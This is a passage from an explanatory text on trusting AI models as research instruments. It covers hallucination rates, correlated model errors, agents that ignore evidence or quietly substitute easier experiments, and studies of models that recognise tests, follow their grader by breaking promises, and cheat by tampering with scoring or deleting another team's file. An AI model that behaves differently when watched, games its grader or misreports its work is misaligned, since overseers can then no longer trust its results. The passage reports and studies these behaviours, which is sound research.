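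A test can also become unreliable as a standard if its questions and answers appear in the training data, because the model may reproduce the answers from memory. If 100 of a test's 500 questions have leaked, a model that gets all of those right and 70% of the others scores 76%, although it would get only 70% on new questions. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, had lost its value as a test. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

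Keeping test questions secret is a partial remedy. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. Scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average, so there was no sign of an advantage from leaks. The ecologist can do something similar by having people label comments written after the model's training ended. Well-known collections of labelled tweets are riskier to test against, because their labels may have been on the web for years.

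### Guessing instead of declining

A thermometer used above its range may show an error message. A language model can also decline to answer, but it often outputs a plausible guess instead. If it guesses while extracting data, the invented figure looks like any other in the table.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" has an exact definition:

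hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, even though only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm's figures from the following two months differ widely between developers:

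| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% |

The apparent rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra needs some caution, because the firm launched a revised version of the test in October.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper published by OpenAI, shows that the usual first stage of training would lead to errors even if the training data contained none, but it also notes that a model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know". A user therefore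 needs both the accuracy and the hallucination rate. Neither replaces testing the model on her own task, since recalling a fact is different from finding it in an article.

### Does agreement between models confirm a result?

If one model might be wrong, an obvious precaution is to ask another. Hacking's argument about microscopes supports this, provided the instruments fail in different ways. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of the comments. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula is:

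P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%.

The ecologist mainly wants to know how far to trust a label on which the models agree. With only two possible labels, two wrong models always agree. If their errors are independent, the models agree on 82% of the comments, and only 1.2% of those shared labels are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the models agree on 91%, and 6.0% of the shared labels are wrong, so requiring agreement removes less than half of the original 10% error rate.

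Measurements suggest that language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option:

| Ranking | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
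|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies, so using two of the best models is not a reliable way to get independent answers.

Random choice is a lenient baseline, because almost everyone finds some wrong options plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one. Each model answers every question five times, and the expected agreement for a pair depends on how often the wrong answers of all the other models coincide on that question. This separates agreement specific to the pair from agreement due to the question's difficulty. But a wrong answer shared by every model is just as harmful to the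 ecologist.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera measured how often different models mislabelled the same texts. When at least one of two language models mislabelled a tweet, both did so 52% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. For the articles about threats, the figures were 63% and 12%. The language models' errors overlapped much less with those of RoBERTa, an older and smaller kind of model that the researchers had trained on human labels for each task. That overlap was 24% for the tweets and 27% for the articles.

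A majority vote cannot correct shared errors. All five language-model set-ups in that comparison failed on 298 tweets. RoBERTa labelled 182 of these correctly, but would have been outvoted five to one each time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not show which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

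Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have leaked. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If three forecasts have equally large errors that correlate at 0.77, averaging them reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 32% at a correlation of 0.2. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee causes errors in every forecast.

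Agreement among language models is weak confirmation unless someone has measured how often they make the same mistakes on similar material. Disagreement is still useful, because at least one model must be wrong and a person can check the text.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping to one version of a model is the easiest remedy. A researcher can download an open model, keep a copy and run it again years later. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put the price of renting a suitable processor at about $0.50 to $1.50 an hour. However, this approach rules out closed models that may suit the task better. It also makes results repeatable without removing any bias in the model.

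Fixed prompts cost even less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's standard script defines each category, lists signs for and against it, and specifies the form of the answer. Registering the prompt and model before the analysis also keeps researchers from choosing them based on the results. Trying several prompts and models costs more but shows how much the results depend on them. In Messing's safety test, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%. Neither design would reveal an error that all the judges shared.

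A random sample labelled by people can reveal such errors, and researchers can use it to correct the estimate, as the ecologist did with her photographs. In Yue and Vance's data, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false trend. But using the labels in a textbook correction based on overall error rates more than doubled the false trend, to 2.02 points per level, because that correction ignored where in the threads the errors fell.

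The price of a valid correction is a wider interval. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera simulated a researcher who has people label 10% of the legislators' tweets:

| Method | Average width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.25 |
| Corrected labels from the best language model | 0.30 |
| Corrected labels from the worst | 0.46 |

In this case the researcher would have done better to discard any single model's labels. Combining three open models narrowed the interval to about the width that human labels alone gave. On the other two tasks, the combination also gave narrower intervals than the best single model, but by a smaller margin. Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which corrections reduced false discoveries but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

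A small sample may also contain few of the errors that matter. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of a set of postings have the feature of interest, and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 contains only about 18 misses (250 × 0.13 × 0.55), and the precision of the correction depends on them.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using three or more imperfect sets of labels instead of a human standard. Methods of this type typically need the labellers' errors to be unrelated in some specified way. Language models often err together, so three of them are a poor choice, and a mix of people, trained classifiers and language models would be safer.

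Finally, a language model can pass part of the work to fixed software, such as a calculator, a statistics package or a trained classifier like RoBERTa. With the same input and settings, such a tool can give the same output every time, and people can verify it separately. On the legislators' tweets, RoBERTa's labels came close to the human result without any correction. But someone has to build and check the tool, and RoBERTa needed a large set of human labels for training.

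The language model still chooses which tool to use and what to put into it. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tests whether a model given the same data and prompt many times reaches different conclusions, as teams of human analysts do. Saving the program from one run lets anyone repeat that analysis exactly, but the researcher has to run the model again and compare the results to find out whether another run would have produced a different analysis.

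## Agents that choose the tests and draw the conclusions

When a language model labels anglers' comments, the ecologist still chooses the comments, defines the categories and decides what the totals mean. A team that asks an agent to find a compound that blocks an enzyme hands over most of those choices. King (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. People generally choose a predictive model's problem, input and output formats, training data and measure of success. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, picks tools, inspects the results and changes its plan. It therefore decides what to measure, when to stop, which analysis to keep and what to report.

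When an agent chooses its own tests, an error in one result can affect which tests it runs next, whereas a thermometer's error affects only a single reading. For example, compound A might score slightly better than compound B by chance in the agent's first simulation. The agent then drops B, searches for papers about A, finds an encouraging one and writes its report. The report names the wrong compound, even though each tool may have worked within its usual tolerance. Testing the simulation and the search tool separately would not show how often this happens. That would require running the agent through many complete projects with known answers.

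### Twenty analyses and one reported result

Suppose the agent tests 20 compounds, none of which has any effect on the enzyme. It tests each at the 5% level, so an inactive compound has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent:

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

Chance produces a passing compound in 64% of searches like this one. If the report describes only the compound that passed, the team will think chance produces such a result 5% of the time.

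The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 20 gives a threshold of 0.25% per test, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive to 4.9%. But the team can do this only if it knows the agent ran 20 tests. If the agent instead analyses one dataset in 20 ways, the analyses overlap, and the chance is usually below 64% but hard to calculate. An agent can also raise the false-positive rate by choosing when to stop. If it tests one inactive compound after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 measurements, and stops as soon as the result is significant, the rate is about 14%.

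Human researchers have always been able to do all this, but it used to take them months. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey. They prompted one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents had to use defensible methods. Here are the results, converted to the same units, for a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27:

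| Agent's instruction | Change in score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two estimates hardly conflict, since the second interval contains the first estimate. Fa and Culjak present the conclusions as conflicting. That conflict appears when someone reads "significant" as "there is a link" and "not significant" as "there is none", and agents now take this step on their own.

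Agents also disagree without being told to, although one might expect copies of a model trained to give the best response to settle on the same analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one fund, and the agents disagreed much as human teams do. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes how agents with different underlying models and assigned personas reach different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

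*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents personas to study the effect of political leanings. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of researchers with opposing ideologies. Of the agents' reports that reached opposite conclusions, 86% passed a review by AI, and 78% passed a review by a majority of human experts. The paper proposes a measure called the m-value, which is the chance that another plausible analysis of the data would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. If 6 of 200 sampled analyses find an effect at least as large as the published one, the m-value is 3%, so the published analysis was unusual. However, if all the sampled agents tend to make the same mistake, the m-value will not reveal it.

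### How agents handled evidence in 25,000 runs

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied the decisions themselves in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They tested three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by repeatedly running its tool calls and feeding back the results. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning along with its tool calls, and the other uses a structured format for the calls.

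The agents worked in eight domains, over more than 25,000 runs. Some tasks were workflows with a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, it had to identify unknown ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, with only a limited volume available. The leading agents came close to perfect scores on some guided workflows. Even the best scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion task and of a task that required working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold.

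The researchers studied the reasoning in 626 traces, which are complete logs of ReAct runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and supplied a supporting quotation. In a second pass, it drew arrows between the steps, for example from a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers then searched these diagrams for patterns, counting a result with no arrow leading onwards as ignored evidence and a hypothesis with no arrow to a test as an untested claim.

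| Pattern in the trace | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Claim left untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Refutation led to revision | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No belief ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

(The text of the paper's appendix gives much lower figures for revision after refutation, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but only the figures in this table fit the overall 26%.)

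Some of the failures were blatant. One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without using the list. Another compared its candidate with the measured spectrum and found that the candidate would give a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. It wrote in its log, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

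The 68% is the share of traces with at least one piece of unused evidence, so it depends on how long the traces are. If each of 20 results has a 5% chance of going unused, 64% of traces will contain an unused result, by the same arithmetic as for the 20 compounds. This may be why Claude, the best-performing model, had the highest rate, since it also tended to make the most tool calls. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any where the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise.

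The labelling probably raised the count of ignored evidence as well, because evidence counts as ignored when an arrow is missing. Claude had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and it saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could not connect a result to a step much later in the run. Experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they mostly checked existing labels and arrows rather than looking for missing ones. Claude also labelled its own traces along with those of the other two models.

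### How often do all the trials succeed?

If an agent has a probability p of succeeding at a task and the trials are independent, then:

P(all k trials succeed) = pᵏ

P(at least one of k trials succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5 and k = 5, the agent has a 3% chance of succeeding on all five attempts and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. It would look excellent on a benchmark that counts the best of five attempts but would be useless to a laboratory that needs the right answer every time.

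Ríos-García and colleagues measured the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials at a task. For the ion and spectra tasks, this probability fell below 5% within four to six trials, about as fast as for an agent that succeeds half the time. The rapid fall means that the same agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task. If the agents had always solved half the tasks and always failed the other half, the probability would have stayed at 50% for any number of trials. However, the researchers appear to have used only tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%, which excludes tasks the agents always solved and makes a rapid fall more likely.

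The same experiment shows how errors carry through a run. The researchers started some agents partway through an earlier run, with its steps already in their logs. In workflow tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve the results. In the ion and spectra tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. When they received nearly all of a failed run, they rarely recovered from its mistakes, and their success rate dropped to 12% or less.

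A faulty thermometer tends to be wrong in the same way each time, so its error is hard to notice but easy to correct once found. If an agent gives five different answers on five runs, its user can at least easily see that the answers may be unreliable. Five matching answers are less informative, because the runs use the same model and may share its errors.

### Can a careless process justify a result?

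Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that until developers train models on reasoning itself, the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". A reliabilist would disagree about the workflows. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of workflow traces, more than in any other group, but they also performed best on workflows. When a simulation follows a set procedure, many intermediate results do not bear on any hypothesis, and ignoring them does no harm. A materials scientist who has seen an agent complete a hundred such simulations correctly has good reason to trust the next one.

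The conclusion holds for the hypothesis-driven tasks, but the low success rates would establish it without any analysis of the reasoning. The reasoning traces matter most when an agent works on a new problem with no known answer. The user then has to decide whether an earlier success rate still applies, and if the agent overrides a contradiction in its own data, she has a reason to think it doesn't.

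The study had no human comparison group, and human scientists ignore evidence too. Einstein and de Haas, for example, stopped looking for errors once they got the value they expected. Mo (2026) also points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that a hypothesis may come from anywhere, even a dream, as long as its justification is sound. But these agents also ran the tests and wrote the conclusion, so a careless process affected the justification as well.

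### Newer models

The models in the study are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole analysis on current ones. The closest experiment is by Zhang and Li (2026), who tested in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* whether agents' answers depend on the data. For 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, they altered copies of the data files, removing the evidence for the right answer in some and reversing it in others so that it supported a different answer. They confirmed each change with a statistic they had chosen beforehand.

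The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in evidence only if it was correct, it changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and it switched when the evidence was reversed. The agents scored 41% on this measure. In one run, an agent chose the gene PECAM1 because it was "the only option left", even though the agent had reported that the gene was missing from the data.

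Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Guessing by elimination is sensible in a multiple-choice test, and a biologist who knows that PECAM1 marks the cells lining blood vessels would suspect a corrupted file before doubting the textbook. But she would report the conflict. An agent that answers from memory is also little use for discovering anything new. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but they often relied on what they had learned in training instead.

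In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models respond to evidence. They showed models up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three quarters of the time. But the models' Brier scores were not significantly better than that of a forecaster who always gives 50%.

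These models did not ignore evidence. On average their probabilities moved in the right direction, but too far. Igoe and colleagues describe this with a slope β, where the odds of a hypothesis are p/(1 − p):

justified change in log-odds = β × model's change in log-odds

With β = 0.5, a result that should raise the probability from 50% to 67% raises it to 80%. Every model had a β below 1, ranging from 0.13 for an open model before training to 0.89 after the researchers trained it to give accurate probabilities. The two commercial models fell in between. The open model's improvement supports Ríos-García and colleagues' view that training can improve reasoning, although weighing short, standardised summaries is easier than running a project.

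Igoe and colleagues also had models choose which experiment to look at next. The best commercial model's choices reduced uncertainty by an average of 0.062 bits, where one bit would settle a 50:50 question. Random choices reduced it by 0.023 bits, and a procedure that used the trained models to calculate each experiment's expected information reduced it by 0.155. When asked directly to choose, the trained model did no better than the others.

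Agents have more chances to go wrong in open-ended work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents work on open research problems, and all 105 of their submissions were incomplete or fell short of the standard scientists had set. A reading of 64 logs found agents accepting results despite contrary evidence and replacing required experiments with fewer or easier ones without permission. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), agents working on a physics simulation had to choose what to measure. Three of the five in the open-ended version chose a poor quantity and defended it with incorrect physics, though agents could use the right quantity when given it.

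In a single run from an unfinished study, *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026), an agent had to find the law of drag in an invented world where drag grows with speed to the power 1.6. Its own fit gave an exponent of 1.54, but it reported the familiar law with an exponent of 1 because that law was simpler. The reported law still predicted new motions well enough to pass the test, so the test did not reveal the error.

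### Searching for refutations first

Agents don't come with calibration certificates that state their error, so researchers have proposed other safeguards. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that trust should depend on demonstrated competence, falsifiability and good intellectual conduct. An agent can produce an attempted refutation as easily as a supporting analysis, so Fa and Culjak want every agent-assisted claim from observational data to come with the best attempt to refute it. Journal reviewers could also use their own agents to try to refute the claim.

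POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang and colleagues built in 2025, puts part of this into practice. It designs a series of tests that could count against a hypothesis and turns each result into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. The scores are multiplied together as the tests go on. For a 5% error rate, the system accepts the hypothesis only if the product reaches 20, because for a false hypothesis:

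P(the product ever reaches 20) ≤ 1/20

Scores of 4, 0.5 and 12, for example, multiply to 24. The guarantee holds no matter when the agent stops, which deals with the problem of repeated looks at the data. But the agent has to fix each test before seeing the result and include every score, because leaving out the 0.5 would raise the total to 48.

Experiments with this approach have had mixed results. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, compared four scaffolds. One was plain ReAct, another had the model propose four hypotheses at a time and pick the most promising, and a third added POPPER-style refutation tests. The fourth, their own EpiCompass, records each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, updates the agent's beliefs and makes the agent review the whole record before it submits an answer. The agents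 had to discover altered laws of physics or the rate laws of enzyme reactions:

| Model | Task | ReAct | Best of four hypotheses | With refutation tests | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Physics | 46.6% | 49.9% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Physics | 37.7% | 40.3% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Physics | 66.5% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Enzymes | 64.2% | 61.7% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
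| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Enzymes | 87.7% | 80.2% | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Enzymes | 69.1% | 70.4% | 67.9% | 85.2% |

Refutation tests helped in three cases and made one much worse, perhaps because a badly designed test can reject a correct law. EpiCompass helped in all six. With the first model on the physics tasks, the share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but did not revise its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a better scaffold can repair some of these failures, which counts against Ríos-García and colleagues' claim that scaffolds alone cannot. Ríos-García and colleagues had tested only two simple scaffolds.

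Fa and Culjak point out that POPPER's tests are all analyses of existing databases. If confounding affects the whole database, only a new experiment can remove the problem. They want agents to design such experiments too, though many laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test.

### Recording each change of belief

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) propose an agent that enters each hypothesis in a formal register with a probability. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can call a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. A reader can use the register to follow each idea from proposal to verdict. In one run, a plausible explanation of how atoms arrange themselves in a crystal started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18, and the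 agent moved on to a different kind of explanation.

For comparison, they ran an ordinary planning agent with the same model, GPT-5.5. It spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The lack of updates is less striking given that the ordinary agent had no register to write its beliefs in and that each agent was run only three times. More worryingly, the agent with the register never overturned a hypothesis it had initially given a probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that its confident guesses may all have been right, or that it may not have tested them severely enough.

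The register shows an agent's beliefs but doesn't make them accurate. If the agent's updates are as exaggerated as in the example with β = 0.5, a hypothesis that starts at 50% and reaches the 80% threshold should have a probability of only 67%. Someone would have to check the recorded probabilities against known outcomes before treating the threshold as a standard of proof.

### Auditing the logs

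Mo proposes a broader system in which research software would log every prompt, output and decision automatically, because nobody can document 10,000 overnight experiments afterwards. Automatic checks would cover everything, while people would inspect random samples and flagged items, and fully review high-stakes claims. Since an agent cannot be held accountable for a claim, each paper would name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. Mo admits that this would take up researchers' time and storage, and that detailed logs raise privacy problems when the data are sensitive.

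There is good evidence that final reports are not enough. Mo cites Luo and colleagues, who studied two AI Scientist systems and found favourable choices of test data, leaks between training and test sets, misused metrics and selection of results after the fact. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them. With a complete log, the enzyme team would also know that the agent had tested 20 compounds, the number the team needs to correct the threshold.

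A named person also needs a definite claim to answer for. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) suggests pairing each claim with a stronger one that the evidence does not support. The enzyme team might state that a compound blocked the enzyme under its assay conditions, but that the team has not shown the compound to be a safe or effective drug.

Zhang and Li prove that even a perfect log of an agent reaching a correct answer can't show whether the agent used the data to reach it. One agent could have produced the log by basing its answer on the data, while another could have produced an identical log but would have given the same answer whatever the data showed. The two differ only in what they would do with other data, so inspecting that one log can't tell them apart.

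An experiment on the agent can tell them apart, much like injecting a known pulse into a gravitational-wave detector. The enzyme team could shuffle the compound labels in its screening data, which removes any real link between compound and effect, and run the agent on 40 shuffled copies. If the agent reports an active compound in 26 of them, its false-positive rate is about 65%, give or take 15 percentage points. This rate reflects all the agent's decisions, including any analyses it left out of its report. The test would not cover a project in which the agent orders new physical experiments, because the team cannot shuffle results that do not exist yet. The copies must also show no sign of alteration. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file.

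## Systems that behave differently when tested

A thermometer might read correctly in a calibration bath but be several degrees off everywhere else. Its maker could test it in a hundred baths and certify it as accurate to within 0.1 °C. Testing it in a thousand more would confirm that figure, but a chemist using it outside the bath would still get wrong readings.

Unlike an ordinary thermometer, a machine that runs on software can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

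Suppose an AI system recognises 90% of tests as tests and errs in 1% of those. In all other cases, including all real use, it errs in 20%:

error in tests = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

error in use = 20%

With 1,000 test cases, the 95% interval for the error would run from about 1.9% to 3.9%. With 100,000, it would run from 2.8% to 3.0%, so the extra tests would only make people more confident in the wrong number.

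In general, let r be the share of tests the system recognises and f the share of real cases it mistakes for tests. Let a be its error rate when it treats a case as a test, and b its error rate otherwise. Then:

error in use − error in tests = (r − f) × (b − a)

The gap between behaviour in tests and in real use disappears if the system can't tell the two apart, or if telling them apart doesn't change what it does. A system can "recognise" a test without awareness if something in it responds to clues that tests have and real cases lack.

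### Reactivity and blinding

Scientists who study people have long had to deal with this problem. *Reactivity in the human sciences* (Marchionni, Zahle and Godman, 2024) uses the term "reactivity" for people's reactions to science that can affect its claims to knowledge. A standard example is an interviewee who says what she thinks the researcher wants to hear. The best-known name for such effects, the "Hawthorne effect", comes from Western Electric's factory at Hawthorne, near Chicago. In studies there between 1924 and 1933, output rose among a group of workers whom managers supervised closely as part of the research.

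The Hawthorne effect is less well established than its fame suggests. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all in the health sciences. Twelve found at least some significant evidence of an effect. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17, so if 50% of people do something when nobody is studying them, about 54% do it when somebody is. In the randomised trials alone, the ratio was 1.06, and the confidence interval included 1, which would mean no effect. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that taking part in research changes behaviour, but that little is known about when or by how much.

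Reactivity doesn't always spoil a study. Suppose the ecologist goes out with anglers to count the trout they keep. Her presence might make them dress more smartly, which doesn't affect her count, or throw back undersized fish that they would normally keep, which makes her count too low. Marchionni and colleagues report that the philosopher María Jiménez-Buedo calls these two kinds of reactivity benign and malignant. Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, adds that psychologists could not do experiments if people did not react to things. Similarly, language models would be useless if their output did not depend on details of the text they are given.

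The usual defence is blinding. Patients in a drug trial don't know whether they are getting the drug, and LIGO's physicists didn't know whether a signal was an injected fake. The philosopher David Teira argues that participants' guesses about an experiment are harmless if they don't correlate systematically with its real purpose. He also says researchers must test whether the blinding worked. For an AI model, that means measuring how well it can distinguish a test from real use.

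### How well models recognise tests

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 logs of AI models being tested and 333 logs of real use. They had 12 models read the logs and answer up to five questions about each, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. A log's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUC, the chance that a random test log scores higher than a random real-use log, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5.

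The system in the thought experiment would have an AUC of 0.95, but error rates in tests and real cases can still differ widely at a lower AUC. For example, a system with an AUC of 0.89 might recognise 88% of tests and mistake 10% of real cases for tests. With the same error rates as before, it would err in 3.3% of tests and 18.1% of real cases.

Part of the models' success may come from the choice of logs. About three quarters of the tests were chats, while nearly half the real cases were logs of agents, mostly working on code. A judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent log real use would get an AUC of 0.60 on that basis alone. Li and colleagues also found that, among logs of real use, all the judges generally rated Claude logs as more like real use than GPT or Gemini logs. The AUC figures above are not corrected for this.

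The study measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on how well they do so unasked. Some models also recognise tests without being asked. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was in, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Within each company's range, the newest model in the study had the highest AUC. Companies have since replaced the models in the study, so current models can probably tell tests from real use even better.

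### Models that follow their grader

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves. Reinforcement learning is one way this could happen. An automatic grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader seems to reward. Both kinds of model produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

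Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then got coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model might take a preference stated in the prompt as a sign that it was being tested.

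They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, with about 300 trials per condition:

| Version | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded, as the 87% shows. Anyone who saw only the 9% would think it fairly honest.

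Results were similar when the documents disagreed about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to follow the grader rose over training, while their preference between users and leadership changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party correctly each time on short programming tasks.

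The o3 versions had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for any publicly available model. The experiment also changed the models' beliefs about what the grader preferred, but not about whether a grader was present. Still, a model that follows its grader's preferences has no obvious reason to behave the same way when it sees no sign of a grader.

### Cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. One agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file another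 team was still using. These are some of the rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

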